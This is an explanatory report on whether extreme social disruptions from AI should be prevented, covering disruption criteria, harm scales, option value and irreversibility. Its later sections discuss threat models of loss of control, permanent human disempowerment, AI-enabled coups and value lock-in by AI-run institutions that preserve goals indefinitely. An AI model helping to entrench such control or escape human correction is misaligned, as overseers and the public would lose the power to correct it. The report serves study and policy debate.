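# Should extreme social disruptions from AI be avoided outright, and how could they be identified?

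## What counts as a social disruption, and what avoiding one means

A social disruption is a change that breaks a settled arrangement in society, such as an institution, a norm, a practice or a shared concept, faster than people can easily reorient themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause many changes of this sort, and much of the public debate is about living with them: who retrains the workers, who answers for a machine's mistake. Some writers and campaigners make a stronger claim about a small number of outcomes. They hold that a few of the changes AI could bring would be so severe that people should stop them from happening at all. The claim comes down to an argument in four steps:

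1. Some of the changes that AI could cause would be extreme.
2. Societies should prevent extreme changes rather than manage them.
3. People can recognise such changes early enough to act.
4. So people should identify the extreme changes and prevent them.

The claim that some changes would be extreme is a forecast. The claim that societies should prevent them is a practical and moral judgement, and someone who accepts that an outcome would be terrible can still prefer to manage it, for instance because prevention would require too much sacrifice or fail anyway. The claim that people can see such changes coming is about knowledge, and it seems the easiest to dispute. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on autonomous robots that keep learning, argues that nobody can simulate a whole society in a laboratory, so the full effects of a profound new technology become clear only after its introduction.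 The case for avoiding extreme disruptions may not require full knowledge, though. For example, an engineer can know that a dam might burst without knowing everything the flood would do to the valley.

In this report, a disruption is "extreme" if it is severe enough, by stated criteria, to be a candidate for prevention. Whether to prevent it remains open to argument. If "extreme" just meant "bad enough that society must prevent it", the second step would be true by definition and give no guidance.

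By late 2026, the question was affecting AI companies' policies. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more for Anthropic's next flagship model. Hours after Amodei's disclosure, the heads of rival company OpenAI wrote in its *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

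### Disruption, transformation and revolution

The core of the definition comes from *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster, 2021), a philosophical paper that describes social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium or an entrenched state of affairs. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023) adds that business as usual cannot continue after such a break. Its opening example is the contraceptive pill, which from the 1960s let women reliably delay pregnancy or decide against it. The share of women studying law and medicine rose sharply soon after unmarried women could get the pill. People also began to marry later, including people who never used the pill, so avoiding a technology does not keep a person out of the disruption.

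Technology can also disrupt concepts. Mechanical ventilators kept some patients' hearts beating after their brain activity had stopped, and doctors could not say whether these patients were alive. A medical committee eventually proposed a new category, brain death.

Both examples are in the past, so historians can trace what changed. Most of the disputed AI outcomes are still only potential disruptions. Hopster calls this potential "disruptiveness", to distinguish it from disruption that has occurred. He offers seven criteria for grading disruptiveness, including depth and reversibility.

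In business writing, "disruption" has a narrower meaning. Clayton Christensen, who popularised the phrase "disruptive technology" in the 1990s, used it for products that existing customers at first judge to be worse, that win a fringe of buyers by being cheaper, smaller or simpler, and that later take the main market from established firms. His favourite example, the small floppy disk, upended an industry but did not alter political structures or the nature of work. Christensen and his co-authors did not count Uber as disruptive, since it sold much the same service as a taxi. Hopster (2022), in *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies*, does count it, but only as a local disruption, because the loss of standard fares raises questions of fairness while the change stays mostly within one trade. An AI product that bankrupts a rival software company is also a local disruption, and it becomes a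 social disruption when its effects spread into other parts of life.

A social transformation is a structural change that is practically irreversible, whether fast or slow. Writing, for example, spread over thousands of years and changed how people think, and no society that runs on it could easily go back. Disruption and transformation often coincide, as they did with the contraceptive pill, but either can occur alone. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted schooling, travel and office life within weeks, but most of the emergency rules later lapsed.

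This matters because the worst outcomes might not arrive as a shock. Suppose control over public decisions passed from people to machines over forty years. The definition of disruption partly covers this case, since it measures speed against people's ability to reorient themselves, and forty years may be too fast for some institutions. But a change could also be slow enough for everyone to get used to and still be impossible to undo. Strictly, that would be a transformation without a disruption, though anyone who favours prevention would presumably still count it among the outcomes to avoid.

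A revolution differs from a social disruption in that somebody intends it. Hopster takes this distinction from Robert Baker's work on moral revolutions, which stresses purpose and activism; the campaign for women's votes is a familiar example. A disruption can happen without anyone intending it, as when a firm automates its invoices to cut costs and a town that lived on the clerks' wages loses its income. AI makes the distinction less clear. If a small group used AI systems to seize a state, that would be a revolution by Baker's test, yet permanent rule by a few is commonly proposed as an outcome to prevent. The argument for avoiding extreme disruptions therefore has to cover both deliberate plots and unintended change, and a safeguard against the first may do nothing about the second.

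None of these terms settles whether a change is good or bad. Business people have embraced disruption as a goal (Facebook's internal motto until 2014 was "move fast and break things"), while the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law used the same word for risks that call for caution. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) argue in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* that disruption is a burden in itself, because it strains people's ability to find their moral bearings and to act together, but that it can still contribute to social and moral progress. The pill fits that description. Proof that AI will be disruptive, even very disruptive, is therefore not by itself a reason to prevent the disruption.

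A technology is disruptive only relative to a particular status quo. Green energy breaks with two centuries of burning fossil fuels but lets people keep their energy-hungry way of life, so Hopster classes it as disrupting one status quo and sustaining another. Wastewater treatment has an enormous influence on modern life but mostly sustains it. Disruption also depends on who is affected. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, bias in the system may hit already disadvantaged applicants harder than the average customer, a pattern that van de Poel and colleagues discuss as "differential disruption". *Rethinking disruptive technologies* (2026) attributes such gaps to unequal resources, because disruptive technologies press people to adapt and those with less money or skill to do so bear more of the harm. A claim that an AI-driven change would be extreme is therefore incomplete unless it specifies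 for whom.

### The outcome and the technology

Because disruption depends on the setting, the outcome people want to avoid is distinct from the technology that might cause it. One such outcome is permanent rule by a small group that nobody else can remove from power. AI might help bring this about, for example by doing the work of soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The same systems also have ordinary uses, such as filling in tax returns. A country could try to prevent the outcome by limiting who may command automated police, or by giving courts the power to shut such systems down, while leaving the technology in use almost everywhere else.

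Hopster separates four levels at which people can examine a technology: the technique (machine learning), the artifact (a particular AI model), the application (automated surveillance, say) and the surrounding society (whom the police answer to). People can intervene at any of them. A ban on machine learning would be the least targeted option, a rule about surveillance would leave the technique alone, and a constitutional reform might not mention AI at all. Even a single technique can have very different effects depending on its design and purpose. As van de Poel and colleagues note, blockchain, a tamper-resistant form of shared database, can be used to evade taxes through electronic currencies or to help African farmers register land.

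Both of the companies that published statements on November 30 rely on this distinction. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on how people build and govern AI, not only on whether they build it. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's statement rules out surrendering human control but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, subject to evolving limits on how far its abilities may exceed those of people. Both companies make their money from AI, so it suits them to separate the outcome from the technology, but the distinction is logically sound whoever makes it.

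However, if every feasible way of building some system led to the outcome, or if nobody could tell the safe ways from the unsafe ones, avoiding the outcome would mean not building the system. OpenAI concedes this in its own sentence, and proposals to ban superintelligence rest on a similar judgement. Banning the technology may also not be enough to avoid the outcome, since small groups held on to power for generations before computers existed.

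### Avoidance, pacing, management and adaptation

Four responses to a feared outcome recur in the debate, and automated office work can illustrate all of them. Suppose AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, become able to do most of the bookkeeping, scheduling and correspondence that offices now pay people to do. Mint's opinion piece *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) points out that firms can replace jobs or redesign the work so that existing employees get far more done. Replacement brings in revenue sooner and does more social damage. The feared outcome is that large numbers of office workers lose their livelihoods and do not recover them.

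Managing a disruption means letting the change proceed while limiting, compensating for or repairing its harms. For example, offices automate and the state helps the people who lose out. A typical measure is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of someone who has to take a lower-paid job. Anthropic proposed it in June 2026, along with tax incentives, capital accounts and a wider social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

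Adaptation changes society rather than the AI systems, so that a given capability does less harm. If health cover and pensions stop depending on an employer, losing an office job harms a person less. Capital accounts could work in the same way if they gave households investment income and made them less reliant on wages. Roughly, adaptation makes people less vulnerable to a change and management deals with the harm it does, but the line is not sharp, and one programme can do both.

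Pacing means deliberately slowing the development or rollout of AI so that institutions can keep up. For example, a government might cap the share of clerical jobs that a large employer may automate in a year, or developers might hold back a more capable agent until retraining colleges have enough places. The case for pacing starts from the difference in speed between AI and institutions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, records five speakers arguing that AI disrupts jobs and skills quickly and on a large scale, that education and retraining respond slowly, and that displaced workers find no workable way into something else. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens with a similar contrast between AI moving at "lightning pace" and slow political institutions.

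When AI companies talk about pacing, they usually mean model safety more than jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the word to mean giving developers enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators the chance to confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. He thinks calls to pause AI made little sense when they began in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra time. A slowdown meant to protect office jobs could have the same problem. If no college opens and no benefit system changes during the slow years, clerks will face the same shock later.

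Avoiding a disruption outright means aiming to prevent it entirely, instead of accepting it and reducing its harms. A government with this aim treats no amount of the disruption as tolerable. For office work, avoidance might mean a law that reserves certain tasks for people, or a refusal to build agents that can run a department unattended. Such measures may still fail, because nobody can reduce a risk to exactly zero, as Amodei remarks about AI in general.

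A government that tries to avoid a disruption outright has to define it much more precisely than one that tries to manage it. A wage insurance scheme for managing job losses, for example, can start paying before anyone knows how many people will claim. But a government that prohibited any job losses from AI would forbid a good deal of ordinary office software. If it prohibited only a lasting state in which most adults cannot earn a living, nearly all automation would remain legal, but people living through the first years of that state might be unable to tell it from a bad recession.

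## Criteria for calling a disruption extreme

A government that wants to prohibit lasting mass unemployment has to distinguish it from a bad recession. Preventing extreme disruptions in general likewise requires criteria that pick out a few outcomes from the many that AI could cause. Philosophers of technology have proposed criteria for how disruptive a change is. Risk researchers have separately built scales for how harmful an event is, and a change can score high on one measure but low on the other.

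### Hopster's seven criteria

The most detailed list comes from Hopster, whose 2021 paper grades a technology's potential to disrupt society on seven criteria:

1. Depth is the extent to which a technology affects deeply held beliefs, values, social norms and basic human capacities. AI goes deep when it unsettles the belief that only people can reason or bear responsibility. A better spam filter leaves such beliefs alone.
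2. Range is the number of domains the effects reach. An AI system that only reads chest scans changes radiology, while a general chatbot turns up in schools, law firms and friendships.
3. Valence is the strength of feeling that a change provokes, whether for or against. Romantic attachments to chatbots provoke a lot of it. Improvements in batteries provoke very little, though batteries are everywhere.
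4. Ethical salience is the amount of moral difficulty a technology raises. Hopster mentions bias in AI decisions as a case. His contrast is the plastic coffee capsule, which disrupted the coffee market in the 1990s and added to plastic waste, but which hardly determines how good a society is.
5. Uncertainty covers both what will happen and how to judge it. If an AI agent signs a ruinous contract, nobody may have foreseen the loss, and people may also disagree about whether anyone made a promise.
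6. Pace is the speed of the change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* asks whether AI will progress gradually enough for people and institutions to adapt or in jumps that cause massive disruption.
7. Reversibility is how easily people can undo the effects. If a generation of doctors learned to diagnose only with AI, a hospital could not return to the old methods just by switching the software off.

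Hopster calls these seven criteria contributing factors rather than necessary conditions, so a technology can be socially disruptive without meeting all of them, and two technologies can be disruptive in different ways. He regards depth as a core criterion and reversibility as arguably a subsidiary one, but does not specify how much weight the others carry. He also acknowledges that the list may be incomplete.

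The criteria also overlap. Hopster notes that people usually find irreversible changes more ethically salient, so adding up the seven scores would count some features twice. The list works well for comparing technologies and for spotting aspects of a change that an economist might overlook. It sets no threshold at which "very disruptive" becomes "extreme", and Hopster does not claim that it does.

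### Extremity as the size of a change

Researchers who try to anticipate AI's effects use "extreme" in a more technical way. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) aimed to clarify the term "transformative AI", which other writers had used loosely for AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. They call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, a property that Hopster treats as subsidiary. They then grade the change by its breadth, which is how many aspects of life it alters, and its extremity, which is how large it is relative to its period.

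This gives three levels. Nuclear weapons illustrate narrow transformation because they permanently changed warfare but had less effect elsewhere. Electricity illustrates the middle level because it changed almost every part of life. "Radical" transformation requires a change extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of existing AI surveillance could already reach the narrow level by permanently altering policing and state power, but they concede that the impact might be much wider if surveillance led to robust authoritarianism.

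"Extreme" here refers only to the size of an effect. The industrial revolution is a model case, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone credit it with raising quality of life. An AI system that ended most disease would also have extreme effects. They leave racial and gender bias in AI out of their framework because they consider such problems reversible to a significant degree. A face-recognition error that leads to a wrongful arrest seriously harms the person arrested, but it is not extreme in this sense. Anyone who cites a forecast of "extreme" effects from AI to support a ban should therefore check whether the forecaster meant large or harmful.

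### Who has the means to cope

Anderson and colleagues come closer to measuring harm, because they count the strain of disruption "pro tanto" against a technology, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. They say disruption strains two capacities, "normative orientation", which is roughly people's grasp of which values and rules apply, and "joint action-coordination". Deepfakes, one of their examples, can strain both. A voter who watches a video of a minister taking a bribe may not know whether to be outraged, and citizens who disagree about whether the video is real will struggle to organise a campaign for the minister's resignation.

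Anderson and colleagues' account is more useful for defining "extreme" when it turns to the resources people need to cope. They point out that these may be "stratified", or available to some social groups more than others. For example, a bank can pay for forensic analysis of a suspicious phone call, while a pensioner who hears her grandson's cloned voice begging for money has to decide immediately whether to send it.

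*Rethinking disruptive technologies* explains in more detail how such differences arise. It borrows the idea of a niche from evolutionary biology to describe the settled pattern of how a person or group deals with their surroundings. A disruptive technology breaks this pattern, and the people affected have to establish a new one, which always involves some "transition costs". They can do this by moving somewhere else, changing themselves, or changing their surroundings. For example, a translator who loses her clients to AI could look for work in a country where customers still want a human translator, learn to edit machine output, or campaign with colleagues for a law that requires publishers to label machine translations.

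All of these take resources that people have in very different amounts. Moving requires money and often a visa, retraining requires time and some prior education, and changing the law requires political influence. Giving up the technology is often not a workable option either, because a person without online banking or digital communication risks being shut out of ordinary life. The people who design and sell a technology have much more control over the conditions of its use than those who must adapt to it.

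An average can therefore hide a catastrophe for one group, so a criterion for extreme harm should consider the people least able to adapt. But unequal adaptation cannot be the only criterion. As social life moved online, people without computer skills or a reliable connection lost access to information and social contact. That was unfair, and a reason to improve libraries and simplify software, but few people would conclude that the internet should have been prevented.

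### Large changes that were gains

In all of these accounts, a change can score high without being bad. Hopster's valence criterion counts delight as much as horror, and ethical salience measures how much moral reflection a technology prompts, whatever people conclude. Three historical changes show that the size of a disruption can be a poor guide to how bad it is.

Hopster lists the printing press among the historical technologies that fit his criteria to a substantial degree. It changed how people store and pass on knowledge and affected religion, science and government, and no literate society could easily have gone back to copying books by hand. It also spread religious polemic as cheaply as learning, so people who feared it at the time had some reason to. Even so, hardly anyone today wishes a fifteenth-century government had stopped it.

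The contraceptive pill scores high on depth because it separated sex from pregnancy more reliably than earlier methods had. It also scores high on valence and ethical salience because the moral argument over it was fierce and continues in some religious communities. Most people in countries where it is widely available probably count it as a gain, but that judgement is not universal. In *Introduction*, van de Poel and Hopster warn of a Western bias in deciding which technologies to call disruptive. The same bias could affect decisions about which disruptions to call harmful.

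The criteria are meant for technologies, so they fit the abolition of slavery, a legal and political change, less well. Campaigners also intended abolition, which makes it a revolution in Baker's sense. The criteria still work when applied to the change itself. Abolition overturned the legal idea that one person could own another. It upset plantation economies, and in the United States it came through a civil war. The resources for coping were also unequal, since the British Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Abolition would score high on nearly every criterion, but it ended an atrocity, and a policy of preventing whatever scores highest for disruption would have protected slavery. *Rethinking disruptive technologies* makes the general point that disruption can be good for people when the arrangement it breaks was harming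 them.

The criteria can also miss a terrible outcome. For example, an established dictatorship might use AI to watch its subjects so closely that no opposition could ever form again. Daily life would continue much as before, and few people would be surprised. In Hopster's terms, the surveillance system would mostly sustain the status quo. His framework also allows us to say that it disrupts a different status quo, in which dictatorships eventually fall, as it did for green energy. But someone would probably look for that other status quo only after noticing how bad the result was.

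The criteria are still useful. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues, 2025) presents social disruptiveness as a complement to the risk-based approach in the EU's AI Act, which seems the right role for it. A high score is a reason to examine a technology closely, but deciding to prevent an outcome requires a separate measure of harm.

### Scales built for harm

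*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of an AI system's negative impacts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define extremity similarly but don't limit it to negative impacts. Under the *AI Harmonics* definition, the printing press would not score high just because it changed so much.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, constructed a scale for harm from loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. The scale has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people an event affects with how badly it affects them. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has started, which includes stopping the AI system from doing further damage. They compare interrupting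 the harm to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. An event could therefore rank low on persistence and still leave irreparable damage.

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. It sorted these into three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harms that people can contain fairly easily, "Bounded" covers great damage that people can still contain at a high cost, and "Strict" covers maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction.

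The definitions are more useful than the measurements. Stix and colleagues used economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both axes, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but long-lasting. The scale is also logarithmic, which makes large differences in cost look small. An event costing about $1.4 billion, the line between Deviation and Bounded, scores 62 out of 100, while extinction, at a notional $550 trillion, or roughly 400,000 times as much, scores 100. They also exclude human disempowerment, the loss of people's power over their own future, because they consider it too uncertain for their method. This leaves out some of the outcomes that campaigners most want to prevent.

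Other scales are based on the number of people affected. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of the world's population over a wide area but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Their examples of catastrophes include the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population, and mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies.

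A threshold based on population share is easy to understand, but it depends on what "affects" means, since smartphones affect far more than a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie partly deal with this by reproducing a grid from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates scope from severity. Scope runs from one person to all future generations, and severity runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life. The 10% threshold is also hard to reconcile with their statement that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions" of people. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million, so a dictatorship that permanently enslaved a country of 60 million would fall well below the threshold.

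Criteria based only on deaths and money can miss political harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale that also covers civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Level 4, "severe", includes up to a million deaths, near-total suppression of rights for hundreds of thousands to millions of people, and a breakdown of democratic institutions with an authoritarian takeover. The broader coverage is an improvement, but the same level also includes financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and a country losing its democracy seems much worse than a company losing $100 million. Placing different harms at the same level makes them look comparable even if they are not.

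For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as several different endpoints instead of using a single scale. It separates recoverable disruption or catastrophe from irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction. Mortality alone cannot rank these outcomes, because people could lose all power over their future without anyone dying, and a disaster could kill most of humanity but leave a small surviving population.

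### A working test

The test for "extreme" in the rest of this report is its own synthesis of these accounts, and no source proposes it in this form. A disruption is extreme, and so a candidate for prevention, if it meets four conditions:

1. Grave harm: it takes away something that a decent life depends on, such as survival, liberty or a livelihood. The size of the change does not count by itself.
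2. Wide reach: the harm falls on a large part of a society or of humanity. A harm that falls mainly on people with few means to adapt still qualifies if there are many of them.
3. Persistence: the harm continues for a long time despite serious efforts to stop it.
4. Damage to corrective capacity: the disruption weakens society's ability to notice that something has gone wrong and to reverse or amend it.

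The printing press and the pill did real harm, but neither did harm that was grave and persistent enough to qualify. The press also made it easier to publish criticism of those in power, which helps a society correct itself. Abolition does not meet the conditions either. Slavery would have met all of them, because it took the liberty of millions of people for centuries and denied them any legal say in ending it. The dictatorship with perfect surveillance also meets them, even though daily life changes little.

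People dispute each condition, and experts disagree about how to rank AI catastrophes in general. SCAI's *Question 9*, from a Singapore government conference on AI, acknowledges that opinions differ on the severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability of AI harms. The test applies only to the outcome, not its probability, so an extreme outcome can be very unlikely.

People disagree about what counts as grave harm partly because their values differ. Grey and Segerie describe a future in which people are safe and materially comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because machines do every meaningful activity better. Some people would consider that a tragedy, while others would welcome it. People also disagree about whether wide reach should be measured as a share of humanity or of the society concerned. The test allows either, since a whole nation's loss of liberty seems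 grave enough to consider preventing, whatever its population.

Judging persistence requires deciding how long a harm must last. A generation seems a reasonable minimum for lost livelihoods, because people who spend their whole working lives without a livelihood gain little from a later recovery. But this figure is a judgement, and turning such judgements into thresholds is a separate task. The next section discusses whether a harm must also be irreversible.

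The fourth condition, about corrective capacity, is probably the most open to dispute. It is included because managing a disruption depends on people being able to see what is going wrong and change course, so the case for prohibiting an outcome is weaker where that ability survives. Mass death counts as extreme even if it doesn't meet this condition, because no later correction helps the dead. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might leave every court and parliament working, but it would be absurd to call it manageable for that reason. The condition still applies to harms that people live through, such as long unemployment or the loss of political influence, though someone who thinks a lifetime without work is bad enough by itself will want to drop it there too.

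## Irreversible change and the loss of the power to correct it

Forty years without work would be a persistent harm, but a later government might still end it. Some people who want to prevent AI disruptions fear changes that nobody could ever undo. But "irreversible" covers several situations, and they do not all give the same reason for prevention.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

Some changes are physically impossible to undo. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed a million people, no later policy could bring the dead back. Human extinction is the most extreme case, because nobody would be left to repair any other damage.

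People could undo other changes in principle, but only through sacrifices they would never accept. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it, and electricity is one of their examples. Removing it now would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and international trade depend on it. Society could come to depend on AI in the same way. If AI agents ran a country's power grid and drug deliveries for thirty years and people then switched them off, patients would die before anyone relearned the old jobs. A country that had kept some staff trained in those jobs could go back with less harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that reversibility is a continuum, and that the useful question is how much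 it would cost to go back.

A change can also last because nobody who wants to reverse it has the power to, even if reversing it would do little harm. Imagine a ruling party whose automated police obey only its leaders. Most citizens might want to dismiss the leaders, and doing so would not harm the country, but they would have no way to do it. Permanent human disempowerment would put the whole species in this position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing decisions to machines does not by itself amount to disempowerment. A city that lets an AI system set its bus timetable keeps its power as long as the council can overrule the system, replace it or change the rules.

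Finally, a change may last because nobody wants to reverse it. Children who grow up with AI tutors might come to see elections as a quaint and unreliable way to choose a government, and their own children might never think of holding one. They could legally bring elections back but would not want to. This case is the hardest to judge because a lasting improvement looks much the same. Hardly anyone wants to bring back slavery, for example, and nobody sees that as a problem. One difference may be whether people could hear the case against their view when they formed it. If the tutors never explained what elections were for, the children's contentment is weak evidence that the change was good.

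Irreversibility is therefore not enough to make a harm extreme. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, and that a permanent change has to be for the worse, and fairly large, before it justifies expensive precautions. Nor is irreversibility strictly necessary, since the working test requires persistence rather than permanence, and a harm that ends after forty years can qualify. The test's condition about corrective capacity mostly concerns the loss of power. Short of extinction, that loss is probably the most worrying kind of irreversibility, because it stops people from repairing other harms, including ones that would have been easy to repair.

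### Option value

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution when the future is uncertain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to loggers. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still log it next year, and may know more by then about what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should lower their estimate of an irreversible decision's benefits to account for the options it destroys.

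Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives is called option value. The OECD prefers the term "quasi-option value" in its guide *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, to distinguish it from an older measure that depends on people's dislike of risk.

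An invented AI case shows the arithmetic. A company can deploy a new system today. With probability 0.7 the system turns out well and society gains 100, in whatever units, and with probability 0.3 it turns out badly and society loses 150 for good. Alternatively, everyone can wait for a year of testing, which costs 10 and reveals for certain which kind of system it is. Society then deploys a good system and shelves a bad one. The expected values, which are averages weighted by probability, are:

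- Deploy now: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25
- Wait, then decide: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 = 60

Deploying now is a poor choice compared with waiting, although its value of 25 would make it look worthwhile if the only alternative were never to deploy the system. The information gained by waiting is worth 45, because it removes a 0.3 chance of losing 150. Waiting would therefore still be better if the delay caused a loss of less than 45.

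This result depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose instead that people can undo a bad deployment, with a total loss of 20 including the harm done in the meantime. Deploying now and withdrawing the system if it fails then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, compared with 60 for waiting a year.

The result also depends on society learning something during the delay. In the earlier example with a permanent loss of 150, if the year of waiting brings no new information, society faces the same gamble a year later and has lost 10 to the delay. Waiting then gives 25 − 10 = 15, which is less than the 25 from deploying at once. The OECD states the general rule that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Amodei made a similar complaint about the early calls for a pause. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can see a technology's effects clearly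 only once it has become hard to change, which suggests that some of the missing information may come only from deploying.

The figure of 64 for a reversible deployment holds only if the reversal always works. If a failed reversal loses society the full 150, deploying now beats waiting only when the reversal works in at least about nine out of ten bad cases. So a company's promise to withdraw a faulty system would not be enough to justify an early release. Somebody also has to notice the fault and have the authority to act on it, and users have to be able to manage without the system.

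People may lose the power to correct a change before anyone makes a final decision about it. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about projects that officials had started without a proper environmental review. Breyer thought that people have a deep-rooted reluctance to tear down what they have built, so a late review may change nothing. A tax office would be in much the same position if it dismissed its clerks before auditors reported on the AI system that replaced them.

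There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty did justify more conservation, but this effect mattered considerably less than settling ordinary questions of value, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for extra caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the effects of a real AI system. According to the OECD, waiting can still help when probabilities are unknown if it gives people better information about them.

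### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which the people who live under a social arrangement can no longer change it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply the term more loosely to any technology so widespread that changing course becomes extremely difficult, such as the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. Rulers have often tried to make their arrangements permanent, but they have usually failed because founders die, successors reinterpret the founding documents, soldiers disobey and rivals invade.

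Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, might remove most of these reasons. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim doesn't settle whether anyone will build such institutions.

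A written constitution can last for centuries, but it cannot answer questions, so each generation of judges decides what it means. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could rule on new cases as the founders would have. Engineers could store exact copies of the system in many places and routinely check the data for errors and correct them.

The institution would also need loyal staff, and AI systems could fill that role. Technicians or other AI systems could compare each working copy with the stored original and replace any that had drifted. AI staff would not retire, so they would not be succeeded by people with different ideas. The institution would still need protection from outsiders, which it would have if it commanded most of the world's economic and military power. A small group might gain that power through an AI-enabled coup, or the major powers might set up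 such an institution together.

The institution could still end or change in several ways. Developers might never learn to make AI systems hold a goal reliably, in which case the institution would not do what its founders wanted, although a mistaken goal could last as long as a correct one. Identical copies of an AI system share weaknesses, so a single overlooked flaw or cyberattack might disable all of them. A rival with comparable AI could defeat the institution. The founders might also have included an end date or a way to amend the goals, which faithful systems would follow.

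Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own argument that this century could shape the very long-term future. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he could link only to informal notes from Riedel. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied a fuller argument, but nobody can test an institution over a million years. The case for prevention doesn't depend on lock-in lasting that long, though. A regime that nobody could remove for three hundred years would be bad enough, and it seems much easier to build.

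The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. One of his examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism. It remained influential, with interruptions, for about two thousand years, even though its supporters had no machine that could preserve a doctrine exactly. Rulers who sincerely believe in their values can still lock in bad ones. If the rulers of 1750 had been able to preserve their values, they might have preserved slavery as well.

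### Irreversible losses on both sides

One objection to worrying about irreversible change is that time runs in one direction, so every choice is irreversible in some respect. Sunstein gives ordinary examples. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he cannot get the afternoon back, and if a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, the oil will not be available when people would otherwise have used it. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends partly on how narrowly someone describes it.

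The objection has force when the benefit given up is a cure. Suppose regulators hold back an AI system for two years, and it would have found a treatment for a cancer that kills 100,000 people a year. The deaths of the 200,000 patients who die in the meantime are as irreversible as deaths caused by an AI accident.

Precautions can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein mentions that countries trying to burn less fossil fuel may turn to nuclear power, which has its own lasting dangers, and that they cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions. Option value can therefore count in favour of delaying protection. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, which the OECD describes, people would pay less for immediate improvements because acting now meant giving up a year of learning. They put the cost of committing early at more than 75% of their average willingness to pay,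 though the sample was only 158 people. Delaying a useful technology may also do the most harm to people who have the least. If regulators held back an AI tutor for safety tests, the delay might matter much more in a village without good schools than in a city that has them.

Sunstein still considers irreversibility meaningful, but he wants people to compare the likelihood and size of the losses from each option. On climate change, he thinks the danger justifies the unrecoverable cost of cutting emissions.

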